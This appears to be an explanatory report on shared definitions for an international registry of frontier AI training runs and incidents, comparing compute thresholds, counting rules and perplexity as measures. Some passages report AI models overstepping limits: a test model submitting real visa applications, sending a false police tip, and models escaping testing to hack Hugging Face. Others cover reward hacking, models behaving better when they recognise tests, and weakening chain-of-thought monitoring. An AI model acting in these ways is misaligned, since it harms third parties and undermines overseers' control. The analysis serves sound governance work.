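# Agreeing definitions for an international registry of frontier AI training runs and incidents

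## What a shared registry would record and why definitions matter

A registry is a maintained record to which several parties report the same kind of information in the same fields. States keep registries of companies, medicines and nuclear material. Governments and AI companies have proposed similar international registries for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. One kind would list the training runs that produce these models. Another would list incidents in which AI systems cause harm or nearly do. Both kinds need shared definitions of "frontier" and "incident", which the parties do not currently have.

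### What each registry would hold

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. Runs vary in size, from updating the model in a phone's translation app to training a new general-purpose chatbot, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run, where each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying 3.7 by 1.2. A US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would take a person doing one operation a second about three billion billion years.

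A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Compute is easy to check in advance, but it is only a proxy for danger. A capability threshold applies a rule above some level of measured or assessed ability. This tracks danger more closely, but someone has to assess the model, and different assessors can reach different conclusions.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, drew up a detailed list of fields for a national registry. Developers would give:

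- their own identity, and whether the model is open-source;
- the model's size in parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), its architecture in outline, and its functions;
- the compute used in training, retraining and post-training (the later rounds that shape a trained model's behaviour), and the hardware;
- the amount, type and provenance of the training data;
- security measures, evaluation results, and monitoring after release.

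Under one proposal, developers would register a model before releasing it and review the entry twice a year. Governments would run the registries, keep sensitive entries confidential and, ideally, recognise one another's registrations. Because these registries would list models, they would not record a training run that never leads to a release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes earlier reporting, with companies notifying their government of frontier training runs while still planning them. They might later have to submit a risk assessment as well.

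A registry needs several terms to describe incidents. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has a fault that makes it double the dose of children's medicines. Until someone asks it about a child, the fault is a hazard. If a parent receives the wrong dose and the pharmacist catches it at the counter, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the child takes the medicine and falls ill, it is an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "AI incident" in *Name it to tame it* for events that lead to actual harm. It calls potentially harmful events "AI hazards", which would include both the fault and the near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and uses "hazard" only for a condition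 of the system itself. Two registries using these different definitions could receive identical reports and publish different incident totals.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares how the European Commission, the OECD and a Georgetown University research centre approach incident reporting. All three cover when the event happened, which systems were involved, what caused it and whom it harmed, but at very different levels of detail. The Commission's draft template distinguishes a start date, an end date and a detection date without defining them, so "end" could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Developers and the firms that deploy their systems would file most mandatory reports. Users, victims, researchers and journalists could file voluntary reports, since they often know things that the companies do not.

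The readers would be regulators, other governments, safety researchers and rival developers, and they would want different things from the record. A government that hears of a very large run months ahead has time to prepare. Engineers who read of a failure elsewhere can look for it in their own systems, and near misses are especially useful to them. Near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, as Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Common fields would let countries compare themselves with one another. States that later want to negotiate a limit or a safety duty need to know what it would apply to. McKernon and colleagues point to national registries of nuclear material, which support global efforts against proliferation.

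Some of these uses conflict. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and note that reporting systems are rarely used for both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer information.

### Four disagreements

Disputes about a registry tend to run together four questions that have different answers.

| Question | For a training run | For an incident |
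|---|---|---|
| What quantity to measure | Compute, model size, training data or tested ability | Harm done, or loss of control over a system |
| How to measure it | Whether post-training counts towards the total | Whether a repeated failure is one incident or many |
| Where to draw the line | How many FLOP | How severe, and whether near misses count |
| Who decides borderline cases | The developer, a national authority or an international body | The same candidates, plus the editors of public databases |

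An episode that Hoefer recounts raises all four. An Anthropic model under test had instructions to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's live site. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

The visa applications did little harm, but they look more serious when judged by loss of control. Federal guidance of October 2026 defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the developer feels the effects. Hoefer thinks the applications look much like one. Counting rules would determine whether they make one control incident, two or 20, and the threshold for "significant" would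 determine whether an incomplete form that nobody processed qualifies. In practice the developer, Anthropic, made the first judgment by reporting the episode to the government.

The scope of "incident" can vary even within one agency. The October guidance, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote with two security agencies, separates control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or information is the target. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the following month, groups attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions as incidents ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). A registry would record different events depending on which document it took its scope from, even though the two do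 not contradict each other.

The same separation works for compute. If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a model's main training and 3 × 10^25 on post-training, a country that adds the stages together gets 1.1 × 10^26, while one that counts only the main run gets 8 × 10^25. With a shared threshold of 10^26, the model belongs in the first country's registry but not the second's, even though the two countries agree on the quantity to measure and on the threshold.

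The questions are best kept separate because they have different remedies. Disagreement over the threshold does the least damage, provided that developers report the actual figure and not merely that they crossed the threshold. If country A registers runs above 10^25 FLOP and country B registers runs above 10^26, anyone can compare the two by counting only A's runs above 10^26. Differences in method can be corrected if the reports list each stage separately. No such correction is possible when A records compute and B records test scores. Any definition will leave borderline cases, so they require an institution with the authority to rule on them and a record of past rulings.

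### The case for defining first

One position holds that the categories must come before the data, because nobody can add or compare counts made under different definitions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, give the problem a useful form. A raw count of incidents mixes at least three things: how readily people report, how widely they use the systems (the "exposure"), and how often harm occurs per unit of use. As a rough formula,

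recorded incidents = share reported × exposure × harm per unit of exposure.

If one country records 200 incidents and another records 100, the first country's systems may be twice as harmful, or it may use AI twice as much or report incidents twice as diligently. A shared definition does not separate these factors, but without one, the two countries' reporting rates cannot be compared because they refer to different kinds of events.

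In their own trial, they used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them. For 2024 the search found two entries, covering two conversations. For 2025 it found 12 entries, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because some entries summarised many cases. The rise is sixfold if counted by entries and at least five-thousandfold if counted by conversations. Both calculations are correct, and a registry that had not chosen its unit of counting in advance could publish either.

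Sidhu and colleagues accept that several classification schemes can coexist, since one may sort incidents by cause and another by harm. But they think conflicting legal definitions create friction that governments must eventually resolve, because a legal definition determines who must report and who is liable. Even the number of jurisdictions that require incident reports depends on the definition. Wei and Heim included China as of July 2025 because it had a rule that companies report illegal content produced with generative AI. Mengesha and colleagues, describing the situation in May 2026, included only the EU, California and, from 2027, New York, presumably because they did not regard a content rule as incident reporting.

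Delay also carries a risk. National regimes are still forming, and Mengesha and colleagues see a chance to establish common methods before those regimes are settled. In *Sorting Things Out*, their study of classification systems, Bowker and Star (1999) stress that standards are expensive to change once in use.

### The case for collecting first

If early categories are hard to change, those drawn up before enough evidence is available will preserve their designers' mistakes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that sorted incidents by technology and was designed before the transformer, the neural-network architecture behind today's language models. Such a scheme would now put most cases under "other".

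The longest precedent is in medicine, where health authorities have revised the International Classification of Diseases roughly every ten years since the 1890s. Bowker and Star looked in its archives for a growing consensus and did not find one. Doctors and governments have disagreed for more than a century about disease categories and how to collect the data, but they have kept collecting it. The classification survives partly because of how it handles cases that do not fit. "Not elsewhere classified" appears throughout but never as a top-level category, which spreads the uncertainty across diseases instead of concentrating it in one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of failures by AI agents, follows a related practice by requiring certain fields for every record and marking the records that fall outside its taxonomy.

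Bowker and Star also describe categories that practitioners built from the ground up. Nursing researchers at the University of Iowa began with a preliminary list of the things nurses do, had a large network of nurses test it through surveys and focus groups, and published 336 "interventions". They later added more than 50 others.

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) offers a theoretical account of why this can work. It studies a natural history museum in Berkeley whose specimens came from professional biologists, amateur naturalists and fur trappers. These people shared no theory of evolution, and the trappers had little interest in science. Star and Griesemer argue that cooperation requires "boundary objects" rather than consensus. These are things flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to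 recognise as the same thing. At the museum, they included stuffed birds and standard forms. For an AI registry, the equivalent would be an entry that a regulator reads as evidence of compliance and an engineer reads as a bug report.

The museum only partly supports collecting records before agreeing on definitions. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, didn't try to change his collectors' beliefs, but he was strict about their methods. They had to record the habitat and time of capture in a notebook with a standard format, and a specimen without a label was nearly worthless. The disease classification always had a list of categories, though a contested one. Both cases therefore support starting with provisional categories and fixed fields, but neither shows that parties can collect whatever they like and sort it out afterwards. The incentives also differ, since a trapper was paid for bringing in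 a skin, while a company that files a candid report may give evidence to a plaintiff.

Unstructured collection is also limited to what people happen to notice. Mengesha and colleagues observe that databases built from news reports favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English over slow and diffuse harms. Categories derived from such data would have the same bias. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled 9,705 news articles from three incident datasets that define harm and incident differently, and used them to develop a taxonomy of how organisations respond when AI fails. This is still a reasonable use of mixed data, because identifying the kinds of response does not require comparable counts, whereas estimating how often each occurs would.

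The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how much to fix at the start. Both need agreement on a few fields and on the unit of counting, but those who would define first also need agreement on the boundary of the category. More detail can also make a classification harder to use. Bowker and Star cite a 1927 manual on joint causes of death whose 8,300 terms allowed 34 million combinations; complete instructions would have filled 61 volumes of a thousand pages each. Doctors filling in death certificates use favourite categories instead of the full range.

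### Four tests of a registry

The simplest test of a registry is whether the parties report to it. Membership proves little, and a legal duty to report also proves little if the reports are not collected in one place. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the EU's AI Act go to different parts of the EU system, and that no body has a mandate to consolidate or publish them.

The reports also have to be comparable, so they need the same units and categories that different people apply in the same way. Researchers measure how consistently people apply categories with inter-rater agreement, corrected for chance. If two people sort 100 cases and agree on 80, when guessing would have produced agreement on 50, they agreed on 30 more cases than expected by chance, out of a possible 50, for a score of 0.6.

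Someone other than the reporter must also be able to check an entry. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company detected this only in late September and told the police in early October. Neither an outsider checking a registry in August nor the company itself would have seen anything wrong. Public databases cannot fill such gaps because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, they contain only what someone has published or volunteered, mostly in general terms.

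Finally, the parties need a way to revise the categories, although each revision could make new figures incomparable with earlier ones. If the registry has stored the underlying facts along with each entry's category, it can reclassify old entries under the new scheme. Otherwise, it has to start a new series of figures.

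## Compute thresholds in law and the measures proposed instead

The EU, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute to decide which models their frontier rules cover. Their thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and they count different computation toward the total. In late 2026 the dispute shifted from where to set the threshold to what to measure, when OpenAI and Anthropic published competing views on what should replace or supplement compute.

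### The lines in late 2026

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold, at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. A general-purpose model that exceeds it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which places extra duties on its developer. This category broadly covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends. The developer may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are equivalent.

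California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has no comparable procedure for adding or exempting individual models. Since January 2026, the law has defined a frontier model as any foundation model (a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. It separately defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. For example, a start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents. It does not have to publish the fuller framework for managing catastrophic risks required of large developers.

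New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same 10^26 figure, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about Anthropic's December disclosures. Amendments in 2026 brought the New York law close to California's and gave it the same revenue test. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, compares all three.

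South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. The Act's safety duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced AI technology and could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A training run can therefore meet California's compute threshold and still fall outside the Korean safety duties.

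| Jurisdiction | Compute line | Other tests | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | Developer may rebut; Commission may designate smaller models | Commission, subject to objection by Parliament or Council |
| California | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the fuller duties | Legislature |
| New York (from 2027) | 10^26 | $500 million revenue | Legislature |
| South Korea | 10^26 | Advanced technology and serious potential impact | Government, by decree |

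The US no longer has a federal threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the 10^26 reporting threshold and set a lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The state laws and South Korea use the same number, so 10^26 is now the most common threshold.

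### Estimating the compute in a run

A developer can estimate the compute in a run before starting it, using a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. Predicting the next token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

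For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 is almost this size. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, reporting 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model in the example would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold with the same amount of text.

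"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the rule should count only those, since the idle parameters perform no arithmetic. For example, a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens requires 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU line. Counting all 2 trillion parameters would incorrectly give 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and place the model above every line in the table.

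A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they sustain, and the training time. If 16,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second run at 40% of peak for 65 days, they perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the same as the dense model above. At 35% of peak, the total would be 3.1 × 10^25. Errors of this size matter only near a threshold.

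### What each rule counts

The formula covers only pretraining, the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. They may also use another model to write some of the training text, called synthetic data.

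Under the EU's Act, cumulative compute includes compute used for all activities before release that are meant to improve the model's capabilities. The Act's preamble lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data.

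These differences can determine whether the 400-billion-parameter model crosses California's threshold. Suppose that during reinforcement learning the model generates 40 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 10 trillion of them. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose also that a separate trillion-parameter model wrote 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text.

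| Stage | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Learning from attempts | 6 × 400 billion × 10 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating attempts | 2 × 400 billion × 40 trillion | 3.2 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| Writing synthetic data | 2 × 1 trillion × 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.12 × 10^26 |

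On a natural reading of SB 53, the total is 9.2 × 10^25, so the model is not a frontier model. If California counted synthetic data as the EU does, the total would be 1.12 × 10^26 and the model would qualify. Quoting only the pretraining figure would understate the EU total by a factor of three.

When one company modifies another's general-purpose model, each has supplied part of the compute. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company that modifies the model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot find out how much compute was used to train it, the company compares its own compute with a third of the 10^25 threshold.

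SB 53 has no such proportion. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and another spends 10^25 FLOP fine-tuning it. If the law adds the two together, the second company has a frontier model with 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, although it did less than a tenth of the computation. Neither company has a frontier model if each counts only its own computation. In the EU, the original developer would already be over the threshold, and the second company would have no provider duties because its fine-tuning used well under a third of the original compute. An international registry that collected only compute figures could receive two entries for this model, one, or none. Asking each developer to name the parent model and list its own contribution separately would avoid this.

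Distillation is even harder to count. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities with far less computation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Applying that rule depends on the developer disclosing which model it distilled.

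### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the main defence of compute as a regulatory measure. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage. Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate from its plans, so a government can learn of a run before there is a model to test. Outsiders can check the number to some extent, because large runs need large, expensive clusters of chips.

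Compute thresholds also exclude small developers because runs that large are expensive. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so a university laboratory is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident.

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination, not as a measure of how dangerous they are. Tests of each selected model would determine what safeguards it needs. The EU's rebuttable presumption fits this role better than California's definition, because EU law provides for cases where the filter selects the wrong model.

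### Where compute falls short

The most serious difficulty with a fixed compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. A threshold fixed between those two figures would cover the first model but not the second.

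Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 suggest that this has already happened. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The post calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since developers might produce dangerous models on smaller, unmonitored ones.

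"Most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to the post points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. The total might also be higher under the EU's rules if the stated figure leaves out synthetic data. Even so, a model can now advance the frontier while staying below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea. A developer with one model above California's threshold would still be a frontier developer there, but its duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not cover models below the threshold.

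Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further, according to 凤凰网. He thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Compute would still be, in his view, perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. If he is right, single-run compute is becoming a poor measure, while a company's total compute remains informative. A registry could record both, but a company's total is little help in assessing any one model.

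Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. This would match the American thresholds to the EU's and cover more of Anthropic's own models. But if the compute needed to reach a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a tenfold reduction would offset only about 27 months of progress.

A second gap is that training-compute thresholds do not count the compute used when people run a model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that frontier laws largely assume models improve through larger pretraining runs, whereas companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation before answering. A 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to produce a 1,000-token answer and about 8 × 10^16 to produce a 100,000-token answer. The longer answer may be much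 better, but neither adds to the training total.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the improvement from 100 times more inference compute typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A developer whose reinforcement learning used 10^23 FLOP would have to raise it to 10^27, which would exceed every legal threshold. Letting the model think 100 times longer would give the same improvement without changing its registry entry. Ord expects further gains from reinforcement learning to require much more inference compute. If so, a training threshold would miss a growing part of what makes models capable.

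Compute is also a poor measure of some risks. A modest model trained on biological sequences could help someone design a pathogen, which is why the revoked US order set a compute threshold for such models a thousand times lower than its general one. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objects more generally that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

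How much these objections matter depends on what developers must do when a model crosses the threshold. If they must take on expensive safety duties, including harmless models is a real burden. If they only have to enter the model in a registry, including a harmless one adds some paperwork, while governments have no record of any model the threshold misses. A registry can therefore use a lower threshold than a safety law can. A lower threshold only partly solves the efficiency problem, since it would have to keep falling, and it does not address compute used to run models after training.

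### Splitting the definition between statute and regulator

Compute thresholds become outdated so quickly that they may need revising every year, but legislatures rarely amend technical statutes that often. One solution is for the statute to set the purpose of the category, the quantity to measure and the duties that follow, while a regulator sets the threshold and the counting rules and revises them as the technology changes.

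South Korea has gone furthest towards this arrangement by leaving the threshold to a decree. In the EU, the threshold of 10^25 is in the Act, but the Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Counting rules such as the one-third test are in guidelines, which the Commission can revise more easily. The Act also lets the Commission designate individual models using other criteria, including size, data, benchmark results and number of users, without first changing the threshold.

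California kept its compute threshold in the statute, SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen it, after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state set out its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). In Ziosi's view (2026, *Trust but Verify*), how California implements the law is important for AI governance in other states and abroad.

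Letting a regulator change the threshold creates two problems. A developer planning a run that will last for months needs to know whether the rules will cover it. A regulator that can lower a threshold can usually raise it too, and companies will lobby for that. A statute can limit both problems by requiring notice before a change, exempting runs already under way, or allowing the regulator to move the threshold only within a range. If national regulators revise their thresholds separately, the thresholds may diverge. An international registry would therefore need its own reporting threshold, below all the national ones, and someone with the authority to lower it.

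### Perplexity as a yardstick

Updating the threshold more often doesn't help if compute is the wrong quantity to measure. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that his call left open how to measure the pace. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist offered an answer in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), proposing that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

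Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. If a test text has N tokens, and the model gave the i-th token a probability p_i before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N) ).

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that root, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the cross-entropy loss or, when they measure it after pretraining, the pretraining loss. A lower loss is better, and the losses of these two models are about 1.39 and 0.69.

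Pachocki put the loss on OpenAI's test set at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for that model. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

The proposal was for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up. Pachocki's measure would provide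 a scale for such limits.

Perplexity summarises a broad range of abilities in one number. It can keep falling after models answer nearly every question on ordinary benchmarks, although nobody knows how low it can go. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it can give warning of abilities that no one has yet tested. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the compute figure drops but perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment making this point by a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The researcher doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone.

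*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR on the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A limit would give less warning at the faster rate. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. At the new rate, the next one would enter Pachocki's window at 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with about a year and a half at the old rate.

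Perplexity does not yet work as a common scale, however. OpenAI measures it on its own source code, which rivals do not have. The figure also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both assign a probability of 1/16 to the same phrase. If one divides the phrase into two tokens at 1/4 each, its perplexity is 4. If the other divides it into four tokens at 1/2 each, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the phrase no better. Measuring loss per character removes this problem, but a common scale would still need a shared test text that no developer has trained on.

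Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could create such a dataset fairly easily. They are more concerned that Pachocki did not say who would adjudicate. Somebody would have to hold the dataset, supervise the measurements and rule on disputes.

### Anthropic's figures and Kaplan's reply

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss figures and argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The article also gave scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. 凤凰网 reports these figures, among others:

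| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2, the strongest released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

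Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313. The losses of Anthropic's models are not directly comparable with those of OpenAI's. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, more than three times that of Fable 5.2, but its AECI score of 176.4 is only three points lower. The AECI comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

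The three internal models matter for a registry whatever measure it uses, because the strongest scores 6.9 points above any model Anthropic has released. A registry that listed models only on release would have shown an out-of-date frontier.

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, as OpenAI's models show. GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but their AECI scores are 127 and 142.5. The later reasoning model o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

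The figures support this objection. The index rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. It rises by less, 16.4 points, from Fable 5 to Anthropic's strongest internal model, even though loss fell steadily over that span. Anthropic's August model is a smaller example, with a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Over longer periods the two measures do move together, and all the 2026 models in the table have lower losses and higher scores than the Sonnet models. Loss gives a rough idea of a model's generation but cannot rank models within one. Pachocki had already named advances outside pretraining as a weakness of the proposal, which is presumably why the proposal refers to "other measurements".

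A compute total that includes reinforcement learning would count the extra training behind o3, but it wouldn't measure how effective that training was. It would also miss a more efficient pretraining method, which perplexity would detect. Neither measure captures computation at the time of use.

The second objection is that developers could game pretraining loss. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan lists several ways to make a model's loss look worse without harming the finished product. A developer could change how the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the parameters) declines at the end of training, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. Customers don't buy pretraining loss, so a worse figure does the developer almost no harm. To get a worse capability score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its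 capabilities.

Larsen and colleagues agree that developers could game perplexity. In their extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. Auditors would notice this. They could read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. But Larsen and colleagues also describe cases with no clear answer. A company that switches from predicting one token at a time to predicting several may be trying to hide its model's abilities, or may simply be using a better method.

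Kaplan's contrast with capability scores is weaker for internal models. A poor score hurts a developer commercially only if the model is for sale, and the models that a pacing limit most needs to cover may never be sold. Their developer could report results from a weaker configuration without losing customers. A capability index would therefore also need an outside tester with access to the model in its strongest configuration.

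Third, Kaplan argues that limiting pretraining alone would push developers towards a riskier approach, in which they apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring mistake in one can teach a model to pursue a high score in ways nobody intended. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

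The evidence for this comes from automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. On a scale where lower is better, misaligned behaviour scored 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with larger and stronger base models behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test, which may explain its good behaviour. The prediction is about what happens when a developer applies more reinforcement learning to the same base model. These audits cannot settle it because they cover only four models from one company and compare different base models.

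Other evidence supports limiting pretraining. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. It also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan acknowledges this but replies that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring. The case for limiting pretraining depends heavily on whether monitors improve as fast as the models they watch, which is not yet known.

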